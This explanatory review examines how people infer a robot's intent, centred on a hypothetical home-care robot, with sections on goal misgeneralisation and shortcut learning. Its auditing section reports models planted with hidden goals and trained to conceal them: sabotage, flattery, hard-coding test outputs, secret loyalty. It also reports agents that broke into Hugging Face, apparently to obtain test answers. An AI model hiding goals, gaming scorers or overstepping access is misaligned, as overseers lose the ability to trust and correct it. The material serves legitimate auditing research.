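# Perceived and actual intent in human-robot trust

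## What intent means for a robot, and why trust depends on it

Human-robot trust is the trust that people place in machines that sense, move and act around them. Researchers in human-robot interaction at first treated this trust mostly as a response to reliability, with people trusting a robot that does its job and losing trust in one that fails. But people also form beliefs about what a robot is for, what its maker intended and what its owner wants from it, and these beliefs affect trust too. When the beliefs are false, someone may reject a robot that would have helped them, or accept one that serves somebody else at their expense.

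### Five kinds of intent

In a hypothetical case, a wheeled robot with a camera follows an elderly woman from room to room in her flat. Its manufacturer built it to detect falls and call an alarm centre if she doesn't get up. A home-care agency installed it and supplied a leaflet describing it as "a companion that keeps you safe". The woman suspects that the robot is collecting recordings that an insurer will one day use to argue that she needs less care than it pays for.

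The *designed goal* is what the maker meant the robot to achieve, which here is to detect falls. The *deployer's purpose* is what the person or organisation using the robot wants from it. The agency, for example, might want to send out fewer carers at night. The *pursued goal* is the goal that best explains what the robot does across situations, whatever anyone intended. Suppose the engineers programmed the robot to keep a moving person in view, as a simple stand-in for watching over the resident. If a visitor walks about while the resident sits still, the robot follows the visitor, and "keep a moving person in view" explains this better than "detect falls". *Stated intent* is what the robot, its maker or its owner says the robot is for, which here is what the leaflet says. *Perceived intent* is what an observer believes the robot, its maker or its owner is trying to achieve. The resident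 believes the aim is to gather evidence for the insurer.

Any two of these can differ. The designed goal and the deployer's purpose differ from the start, since a company can build a fall detector in good faith and an agency can buy it to save on wages. The designed goal and the pursued goal differ on the afternoon of the visit, when the robot follows a guest. This is dangerous because a robot that follows moving people can miss a woman lying on the kitchen floor. The pursued goal also conflicts with the deployer's purpose, because the agency cannot safely cancel night visits and rely on such a robot. The leaflet matches none of the three. It promises company, which the engineers never tried to provide, and leaves out the staffing. Its promise of safety may be sincere, but it poorly describes what the robot does when a guest stands up.

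Perceived intent can differ from any of the other four, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about another. Here, the woman is wrong about all four. If the agency had agreed to pass recordings to the insurer, she would be right about the deployer's purpose but still wrong about the designed goal. Her daughter has read the leaflet and believes it, so her belief matches the stated intent but misses the agency's interest in wages. A grandchild who says the robot chases whoever walks is right about the pursued goal but has no idea of the designed one. An *intent mismatch* is a difference between perceived intent and the designed goal, the deployer's purpose or the pursued goal, and the term is of little use unless the writer specifies which of the three is meant.

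The same conditions exist in real care settings. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that work alongside sensors for fall alerts. It points to conflicts of interest in which clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on what a system records and shares. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) warns that if a robot passes information about residents' physical and psychological condition to care staff without consent, residents could come to feel that the staff are watching them through the robot. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that users who get no clear account of a robot's data collection may suspect hidden surveillance. These claims concern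 what could happen, not how many people have felt this way, but they make the woman's suspicion plausible.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one can be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, such as delegating a task, complying with advice or taking over the controls. Lee and See borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived intent is one of the beliefs at the start of this chain. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as workload, confidence in one's own skill, lack of time to switch the machine on, or a set-up effort that outweighs the benefit.

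So the woman may rely on the robot without trusting it. Once the agency cancels the night visits, she leaves it running because nobody else would find her. A neighbour may trust his own robot completely but keep it in a cupboard because charging it is a nuisance. Hours of use would be a misleading measure of trust for both of them.

Much of the vocabulary for trust in machines comes from research on trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. (In Lee and See's chain, this willingness is an intention that comes one step after trust.) Their definition applies only when the trusting person perceives the other party as acting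 with volition, and Mayer and colleagues argue that trust is more than prediction. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reduce the many reasons for thinking someone trustworthy to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See match these with three grounds for trusting automation: performance, purpose and process.

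| Trust in a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) |
|---|---|
| Ability: skill and competence within a particular domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive | Purpose: why someone developed the automation, and whether its use falls within what the designer intended |

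The grounds for trust can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor who has exceptional ability and known integrity but no particular attachment to the employee. Perhaps the employee should not confess a mistake to this mentor, who might use the confession in whatever way helps the company most.

A user deciding whether to trust a machine can watch its performance and sometimes study its process, but its purpose comes from the people who commissioned and built it. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and whether operators credit a machine with a good purpose often depends on whether anyone has told them what the designer meant. Operators can learn this before anything else about the machine. Lee and See cite work by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of an automated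 system's purpose trusted it highly from the outset for that reason. In friendships and marriages, trust tends to develop in the opposite order, from observed reliability to faith in the other person's motives. Someone unpacking a new robot has not yet seen how reliable it is and has only the leaflet to go on.

People also infer one ground for trust from another, such as purpose from process or process from performance, and Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict. If the woman's robot follows her into the bathroom, which seems odd for the companion described in the leaflet, she has reason to revise her view of its purpose even though nothing has malfunctioned.

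Purpose and benevolence match less closely than the table suggests. A robot that an insurer had commissioned to collect evidence would be doing exactly what its designer intended when it collected that evidence, but it would not be acting in the resident's interest. Lee and See drew many of their examples from cockpits, ships and process plants, where designer and operator mostly want the same result. In a home there is often a third party, the deployer, whose wishes their definition of purpose does not cover. For a home robot, one has to identify the designed goal and the deployer's purpose separately and ask whether each favours the resident.

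### Treating a machine as if it had goals

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains why it is often sensible to ascribe a purpose to a machine. Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is hopeless for a whole game but right for noticing that the machine is unplugged. Someone taking the *design stance* knows what each part of the program is for and assumes that each part does its job. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the computer as having beliefs and goals and works out the most rational move given those beliefs and goals. Dennett judged that, even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better to treat the machine rather like an intelligent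 player.

The opponent can reason this way without believing that the computer has a mind. Dennett claims that ascribing beliefs and goals to the computer yields useful predictions, and that these predictions are the same whether we speak of its beliefs or its information store. People's stance can also change with their role. The engineer who maintains the woman's robot thinks about its person-tracking routine, while the woman thinks about what the robot is trying to do. Both are reasonable ways to predict a machine's behavior.

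To predict the robot's behaviour from its intent, she has to attribute the right goal to it. If it gathers evidence for the insurer, she should expect it to watch closely while she carries shopping up the stairs and less closely once she lies down. If it watches for falls, she should expect it to watch most closely when she is on the floor. She may have attributed the wrong goal to the robot, but she was not wrong to take the intentional stance towards it.

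Explaining a robot's behavior from the design stance does not necessarily reveal its designer's intentions. Dennett also applies this stance to plants, as when he predicts that heavy pruning will stimulate denser foliage. A functional description such as "it keeps moving people in view" can therefore be correct without describing anyone's intentions, so the goal a robot pursues needs its own term.

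### The objection that robots have no intentions

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, put the sociological case against speaking of interpersonal trust in robots. Trust between people is a mutual commitment. One person submits to the other's judgement, each may make claims on how the other should behave, and the trusted party could betray the trusting one. A robot meets none of these conditions. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, they separate disappointment from betrayal, which requires self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot can disappoint, because it malfunctions or because its owner expected too much, but it cannot strictly betray anyone. A sociologist might well conclude that roboticists have made a category error and are studying reliance under the name of trust. (By reliance they mean an attitude towards a dependable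 tool, whereas Lee and See mean the act of using it.)

If this is right, benevolence and integrity look like the wrong words for a machine. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) accept that robots are not greedy and that an artificial agent's choices reflect how its developers programmed it, but they still use the words. They argue that as robots receive more authority to decide, people need some way to describe how they judge those decisions, even if trust in a robot remains fundamentally different from trust in a person.

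The stronger reply is that people's attributions affect trust whether or not they are true. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) note how easily people credit robots with thoughts and intentions. Wacquez and colleagues themselves grant that people project norms onto robots and can react to a robot's breach much as they would to a human's, though they add that much of the evidence comes from scripted scenarios, often shown as online video. Kox and colleagues had participants rate a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity during a simulated military mission and found no differences between virtual human and robotic partners. This null result does not prove that people judge the two alike, but it does not support the idea that these words become meaningless when the partner is a machine.

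*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) offers a further hint, though it examined trust in an AI assistant built into an online platform rather than in a robot. Perceived intelligence was most strongly associated with trust in the assistant's ability (coefficient 0.651, against 0.364 for benevolence). Human-likeness had an additional association with trust in its benevolence (0.335), but no significant one with trust in its ability or integrity. People who found the assistant humanlike were thus more inclined to think it had their interests in mind, although the data cannot show which impression came first.

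However, Kox and colleagues cite experiments by Hidalgo and others, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcomes of their decisions. If that holds widely, perceived benevolence matters less for trust in a robot than for trust in a nurse.

It would still count in the woman's case, because the objection applies only to the robot. The company, the agency and the insurer have intentions in the full sense, and any of them could betray her. Wacquez and colleagues observe that institutions design, build and deploy robots, that people trust these institutions to differing degrees, and that research on social robots has almost entirely ignored this. Someone who believes that an insurer is behind the camera holds a factual belief about an organisation, which may be true or false but is not a category error.

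### Calibrated trust, and what it leaves out

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how finely it tracks differences in capability, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system.

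All these measures compare trust with capability. *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* (Cameron, de Saille and colleagues, 2021) lists Lee and See among the prominent works that treat trust as confidence in a machine's performance. That is unfair to their review as a whole, which makes purpose one of three grounds for trust, but it does describe the diagram in which they plot calibration. Cameron and colleagues add that people may distrust even an extremely capable robot because they do not find it socially trustworthy.

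The woman in the flat may know exactly how reliable the robot is: it never loses track of her, its camera works in the dark, and its recordings are clear. These facts make the robot more welcome if it is there to detect falls, but more alarming if it is there to inform on her. Kox and colleagues give a real example in the security robots that patrol car parks to deter break-ins. People who feel that such a robot intrudes on their privacy may distrust it, its developers and its deployers because of its purpose rather than its performance, so better detection of suspicious behaviour would not reassure them.

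Misjudging intent can also lead people to trust too much. Suppose the agency does pass recordings to the insurer. The daughter has checked the fall alarm herself and found it dependable, so she is right about its performance, but she still overtrusts the arrangement. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of the hidden catches people imagine behind generous offers, similarly suggests that false information about a robot's autonomy or self-interest could leave users with uncalibrated trust. The study did not measure this effect.

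Calibration therefore has to be judged separately for each ground of trust. This assumes that people can trust different aspects of one robot to different degrees, which *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested with 798 participants. Trust in the robot's performance has to be compared with its record of detected and missed falls, and trust in its purpose with what the company built it to do, what the agency wants from it and where the recordings go. Until someone has established those facts, nobody can tell whether the woman distrusts a harmless machine or is right that it is being used to inform on her.

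## Establishing what the robot is built to do and what it actually pursues

To find out whether the woman is wrong about her robot, someone has to record what the robot is for and the source of each piece of information. Otherwise, a researcher who asks residents about the robot's purpose can compare their answers only with the leaflet.

### A record of purposes

The maker's goal and the deployer's goal get separate entries. A third entry gives the objective or instructions for the controller, the part of the robot that chooses its actions. The record should also list the data that leave the robot, who receives them, and the trade-offs that the maker or deployer has already settled. For the home-care robot it might look like this:

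| Entry | Home-care robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's goal | Detect falls and call the alarm centre if the resident does not get up | Design requirements, interviews with engineers |
| Deployer's goal | Keep residents safe with fewer carers on night duty | The agency's business case, rotas from before and after installation |
| Objective given to the controller | Keep a moving person in view; raise the alarm if a person in view stays on the floor | Program code; for a trained robot, the reward and the training data; for one run by a language model, its written instructions |
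| Data leaving the robot | Alarms and short video clips to the alarm centre; a monthly activity summary to the agency | Network traffic, contracts |
| Speed against safety | The robot never exceeds walking pace, so it is less likely to knock her over but takes longer to reach her | The maker's risk assessment |
| Security against privacy | The camera stays on at night and in the bathroom, so it can catch falls there but also films her undressing | The agency's settings, and the name of whoever chose them |

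The evidence column is a check on flattering answers. A manager may sincerely say that the agency bought the robot for safety, while the rotas show that the agency halved the night shift in the same month. In that case, both safety and reduced staffing belong in the record as purposes.

Network traffic reveals only the first recipient of the data. If the agency forwards its monthly summaries to an insurer, an engineer inspecting the robot won't detect this, so somebody has to read the agency's contracts. Trade-offs need an entry because people easily misread their effects. A daughter who sees the robot roll slowly towards her mother on the floor may conclude that its makers did not care, when they had capped its speed to protect her mother.

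The table omits the goal the robot actually pursues because nobody can copy that goal from a document. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar distinction for agents that learn from rewards. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimise in a new setting the behavioural objective. With a robot, an error can occur earlier, because the reward or program may already fail to express what the maker meant.

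### An objective that leaves something out

The home-care robot's objective contains this earlier kind of error, since "keep a moving person in view" does not mention the resident.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) documents a comparable failure in robots that pick up objects on request. Vision-language-action models control these robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers train the models on recorded demonstrations. They want the robot to pick up the object named in the instruction, but the training objective scores only how closely the model's movements match the recorded ones. It does not separately reward checking that the named object is there.

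The researchers showed the robot a single object and asked for either that object or a different one, with 20 attempts for every pairing. The robot almost always grasped the object in front of it, whichever one they requested. They blame training aimed solely at predicting actions, which they say gradually eroded the connection between words and images that the model had inherited from its earlier training. A standard trial would miss this problem because testers normally ask for something that is on the table.

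### A learned goal that matched the intended one only in training

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. This differs from a lack of skill, where the agent gets stuck or runs into an obstacle.

Langosco and colleagues' main case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training it was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Moving the coin created a *discriminating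 case*, a situation in which two candidate goals ("get the coin" and "move right") lead to different behaviour.

"Move right" was itself only a hypothesis, since an agent heading for the wall would behave in much the same way. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured "move right". Their formal account treats the question as one of probability:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

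Langosco and colleagues treat a candidate goal as more credible the better it predicts what the agent did and the more plausible it was beforehand. They also compare explanations that give the agent a goal with explanations in which it follows a policy without pursuing any goal. They speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the goal-based explanations predict the behaviour better on average and the agent still earns little reward. This comparison resembles Dennett's choice between the intentional stance and the design stance, but uses probabilities. Langosco and colleagues could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world, but someone testing a household robot will usually only be able to compare a few candidate goals.

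Success rates can hide a mismatch between the intended goal and the one an agent pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected it in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it on the way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

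More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. So the record for a trained robot should list what varied during training and what stayed the same.

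Robots that learn from demonstrations fail in a similar way, which roboticists call shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real robot on two sets of recordings. One set paired the first camera position with the first instruction, and the other paired the second with the second. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first task, because it had learned to choose its task by the camera's position.

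Xing and colleagues trace such failures to researchers' practice of pooling many small collections of robot data, each with its own rooms, viewpoints and tasks. They score how much an irrelevant feature, such as viewpoint, reveals about the task. For two collections with nothing in common, the score is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety within the collections. If there is no variety, the score is 1 and viewpoint completely reveals the task. If C is 12, the score falls to 0.25. Overlap between the collections also weakens the link between viewpoint and task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

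*APT* (2026) explains why training does little to correct the error. Suppose someone looking at the scene could almost always guess the instruction, leaving at most a small uncertainty ε about it. A robot that ignores instructions can then achieve a training error at most ε worse than one that uses them. Ignoring them is also simpler, and training tends to find the simpler solution.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, four robot models headed for the object from the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Two of the models were also tested on real robots. One picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested object in 5.8%. For the other, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. Anyone who had tested these robots only with the usual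 instructions would have thought the robots were following them.

A trained version of the home-care robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its maker trained it on recordings of young actors falling onto blue gym mats. The robot could learn to call for help when someone lies on a blue mat. That rule would fit every recording, and the robot would pass any test in the same studio. A tester could expose the error by asking one actor to fall on kitchen tiles and another to lie down on a mat and stretch.

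### How developers audit models for hidden goals

The CoinRun researchers already had a rival goal in mind when they moved the coin, but developers of language models often don't know which unintended goal to look for. They test their search methods with auditing games. One team trains a goal into a model, and usually also trains the model to avoid revealing it. An investigator who doesn't know the goal then tries to identify it. Because the first team knows the goal, it can count how often investigators find it.

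One much-used game involves a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its hidden goal is to exploit the preferences it wrongly attributes to them. One of its false beliefs, described in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the hidden goal.

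Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI investigator that attempted the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something readable. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on its first hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the investigator on this game, so the figures may overstate its ability.

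Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached or being secretly loyal to Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and the researchers then trained all of them not to confess to it. The investigator, another language model, made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was correct.

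Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tools did not require access to the target model's internals. With the best one, a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, and the success rate rose to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

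Tools for inspecting or altering a model's internal activity helped somewhat with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. One tool, meant to push internal activity towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator also sometimes missed the answer despite good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs, one tool's output pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest models, which had learned from examples and received the stronger training against confessing.

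Developers can look more directly if they have the right models to compare. The method in *Diff Mining* compares a model before and after its final training and lists the words whose likelihood changed most. For the model with 52 false beliefs, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of those beliefs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports internal features that plainly named a planted goal, the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the features for this and two other planted goals eliminated the behaviour. However, the researchers had ranked the features by comparing prompts that triggered the goal with prompts that did not, and an auditor who did not already know the goal would not know which prompts to use.

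Human judgement still made a difference in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher used its output to classify all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the auditor flagged only one saboteur. It had correctly marked individual conversations with the other two as sabotage, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a model that tried to.

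It is also unclear how well any of this applies to goals that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they did so to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*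 (2026) concludes that the agents had already found a way to derive the answers and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. However, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, and these were often unreliable.

### What carries over to robots

None of these audits involved a robot, so we cannot infer from their success rates how often an auditor would find a hidden goal in one. Some of the methods should work when a language model chooses a robot's actions. An auditor can question the model, give it sentences to complete and read the reasoning it recorded before each action.

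The auditor should also vary who the robot deals with. One model in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. This let the investigator catch the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the versions with the milder training against confessing. A home robot might similarly behave one way with an agency inspector and another with a resident alone at night.

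A deployer can also give a robot a hidden goal through its instructions, without training it. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers gave a flight-booking assistant secret instructions to book only American Airlines, even at far higher prices, and then questioned it about its objectives. An agency could likewise instruct a talking robot to discourage residents from calling a carer. Asking the robot about this is a weak check, since the agency may also have instructed it to deny the goal. An auditor should ask for the instructions and confirm that the robot in the flat is running them.

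A learned policy that turns images directly into movements may be unable to converse or produce written reasoning. Inspecting its internals can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues could accurately recover the newly requested object from their models' internal activity, even as the robots reached for the old one. An auditor who found "the red cup" represented inside such a robot might wrongly conclude that the robot was going for it. The models did still respond to language. On one set of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from at least 97% to 12% or less. Behaviour is better evidence here, and the tests that exposed the failures described above are easy to repeat. An auditor can ask for something absent, name a different object in the same scene, or move the camera.

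For the home-care robot, a tester could have a visitor walk around while the resident sits still, then stage a fall in the kitchen while the visitor is in the hall. If the robot stays with the visitor both times, the tester would record its pursued goal as "follows whoever is moving, and reports a fall only if it happens to see one". The record should also list the rooms, floor surfaces and people that the tests covered.

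## How people infer a robot's goal from its behaviour

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) reports what students saw in a short silent film of moving cardboard shapes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with one side that opens and closes like a door. At the end, the circle and the small triangle leave the screen and the large triangle butts against the rectangle (Gottschall, 2021, *Our storytelling nature*). None of the shapes has a face. Earlier studies of facial expression had made Heider and Simmel doubt that faces alone tell us much about other people.

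The viewers were 114 women at Smith College, divided into three groups (Gordon and Hobbs, 2017). Heider and Simmel asked one group to write down what happened and another to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% described the large triangle as aggressive or a bully, 75% described the circle as fearful or meek, and 61% took the circle to be female. They agreed less about the small triangle, which 47% called brave or defiant and 36% called sly or clever. The instruction to see persons probably encouraged some of these answers, but the viewers still largely agreed about the large triangle from movement alone.

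The woman with the home-care robot is in a similar position. She can't read its program or the agency's contracts, so she has to work out what it is trying to do by watching a camera on wheels go from room to room.

### Reasoning backwards from an action

One explanation for the viewers' agreement is that people work backwards from actions to the goals behind them. Someone who wants coffee plans a route to the coffee machine, and an observer who sees him take that route can infer that he wants coffee. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built a mathematical model of this process in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. It rests on what they call the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents plan more or less rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs about the world. If the man walks past the coffee machine to the window, his route is inefficient for getting coffee,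 which counts against that goal. A detour counts against it much less if a fallen chair blocks the direct route.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* tested several models of how people infer goals in two experiments, covering judgements made both during and after an action. Children reason similarly. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), five-year-olds attribute beliefs and desires to others by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least cost, though how this ability begins in infancy is still unclear.

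*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to goals that concern somebody else, using scenes in which one agent tries to climb a hill or open a box and another helps or gets in the way. The woman faces this kind of question, since she wants to know whether the robot is trying to help her.

The model uses Bayes' rule. The previous section used a short form of it to compare the goals that a trained agent might have learned. For an observer with a list of candidate goals, the full form is:

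P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′, s) × P(g′)

- g is one candidate goal, such as detecting falls.
- a is the action the observer has just seen, and s is the situation in which it happened.
- P(g) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to goal g before seeing the action.
- P(a | g, s) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with goal g would act this way in this situation.
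- Σ means that the observer adds up the products for every candidate goal g′ on the list, so that the final probabilities sum to 1.
- P(g | a, s) is the *posterior*, the probability the observer gives to goal g after seeing the action.

The principle of rationality gives the likelihood of an action a, given a goal g and a situation s. This is commonly written as P(a | g, s) ∝ exp(−β × C), where C is the total effort of reaching g if the agent starts with a, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the action that requires the least effort. Even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal when β is large, but when β is zero the agent acts at random and its actions reveal nothing about its goal. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy should therefore infer less from its movements than someone who thinks it is skilful.

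### One visitor against many nights

Suppose that in the robot's first week the woman is still inclined to believe the leaflet. She gives a probability of 0.7 to the goal of detecting falls and 0.3 to monitoring her for the insurer. One night the robot follows her into the bedroom. She thinks a fall detector would do this with probability 0.6, because people fall on the way to bed, and a monitor with probability 0.8. A few days later a friend visits and the robot withdraws to the hall. She thinks a fall detector would do this with probability 0.9, because the friend could call for help, and a monitor with probability 0.1, because it would probably stay to record how well she copes with company.

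| What she sees | Likelihood if it detects falls | Likelihood if it monitors her | Probability of fall detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.70 |
| It follows her into the bedroom at night | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| It withdraws when a visitor arrives | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

For the night in the bedroom, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for fall detection and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for monitoring. Dividing 0.42 by the total of 0.66 gives fall detection a probability of about 0.64. This is the prior for the visit, where the products are 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 and 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. Dividing 0.576 by their total raises the probability to about 0.94.

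How far each observation changes her mind depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. For the bedroom it is 0.6 to 0.8, or 0.75, which is close to 1 and so barely changes her mind. For the visit it is 9, and it would take eight more nights in the bedroom to cancel that effect. If the robot follows her along the corridor by day, which both goals make equally likely, the ratio is exactly 1, and she would learn nothing about which goal it has even after a year of this. The visit helps her tell the two goals apart, as the moved coin does in CoinRun, although nobody arranged the visit as a test.

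Even the figure of eight nights overstates how much she can learn from the robot following her into the bedroom, because it treats each night as separate evidence. A robot that runs the same routine every evening will follow her every evening. If she already knows that it has a fixed bedtime routine, a second night adds almost nothing to the first. A resident who says "it comes in *every* night" may feel that the evidence is growing when she is seeing the same fact repeatedly.

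She can also calculate correctly and still be wrong. In the earlier example, the robot followed the visitor because it was keeping a moving person in view. Suppose the woman sees the robot do this instead of withdrawing. Neither of her two explanations predicts it well, but she may think a spying robot more likely to follow her friend, say with a probability of 0.2, against 0.05 for a robot that detects falls. The probability she gives to fall detection then drops from 0.64 to about 0.30. She now thinks the robot is probably spying, because Bayes' rule divides belief only among the explanations she has thought of, and the true one wasn't among them.

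### When people explain a robot by its goals

All this assumes that people reason about robots in terms of goals rather than motors and code. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared judgements of a person and a humanoid robot. Ninety university students saw eight pictures of someone called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 students and a robot for 43. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, a personality trait and an uncontrollable event.

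In a study by Thellman and colleagues, the average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for a person and 4.16 for a robot. Participants rated the robot as having slightly less control over its behaviour (4.08 against 4.61), especially over lying and being happy. They agreed with one another almost as closely about the robot as about the person. Twelve ratings of causes differed significantly between the person and the robot, and nine of these concerned goals or personality. Oddly, participants found a conscious goal a more plausible cause of the robot's mishaps than of the person's, both for a burnt cake (2.3 against 1.4) and for a broken glass (2.5 against 1.6). Thellman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the robot's bad behaviour also looked more intentional, so their study cannot settle that point.

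The captions also contained much of the interpretation that participants would otherwise have had to make. Saying that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies that Ellis intends to deceive. The experiment shows that people accept much the same explanations for a robot's behaviour as for a person's, but not that they could find the right explanation by watching.

Zerka (2023), in *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, found that people were at least as inclined to see intention in a robot's ambiguous accidents as in a human's, which gives some support to the finding about mishaps. She suggests that people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. On this view, a robot cannot have an accident, because somebody wrote the instruction that caused it. If so, people who say "it did that on purpose" may be talking about the programmer. A researcher should ask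 whether they mean the goal the robot pursues or the goal its maker designed it for.

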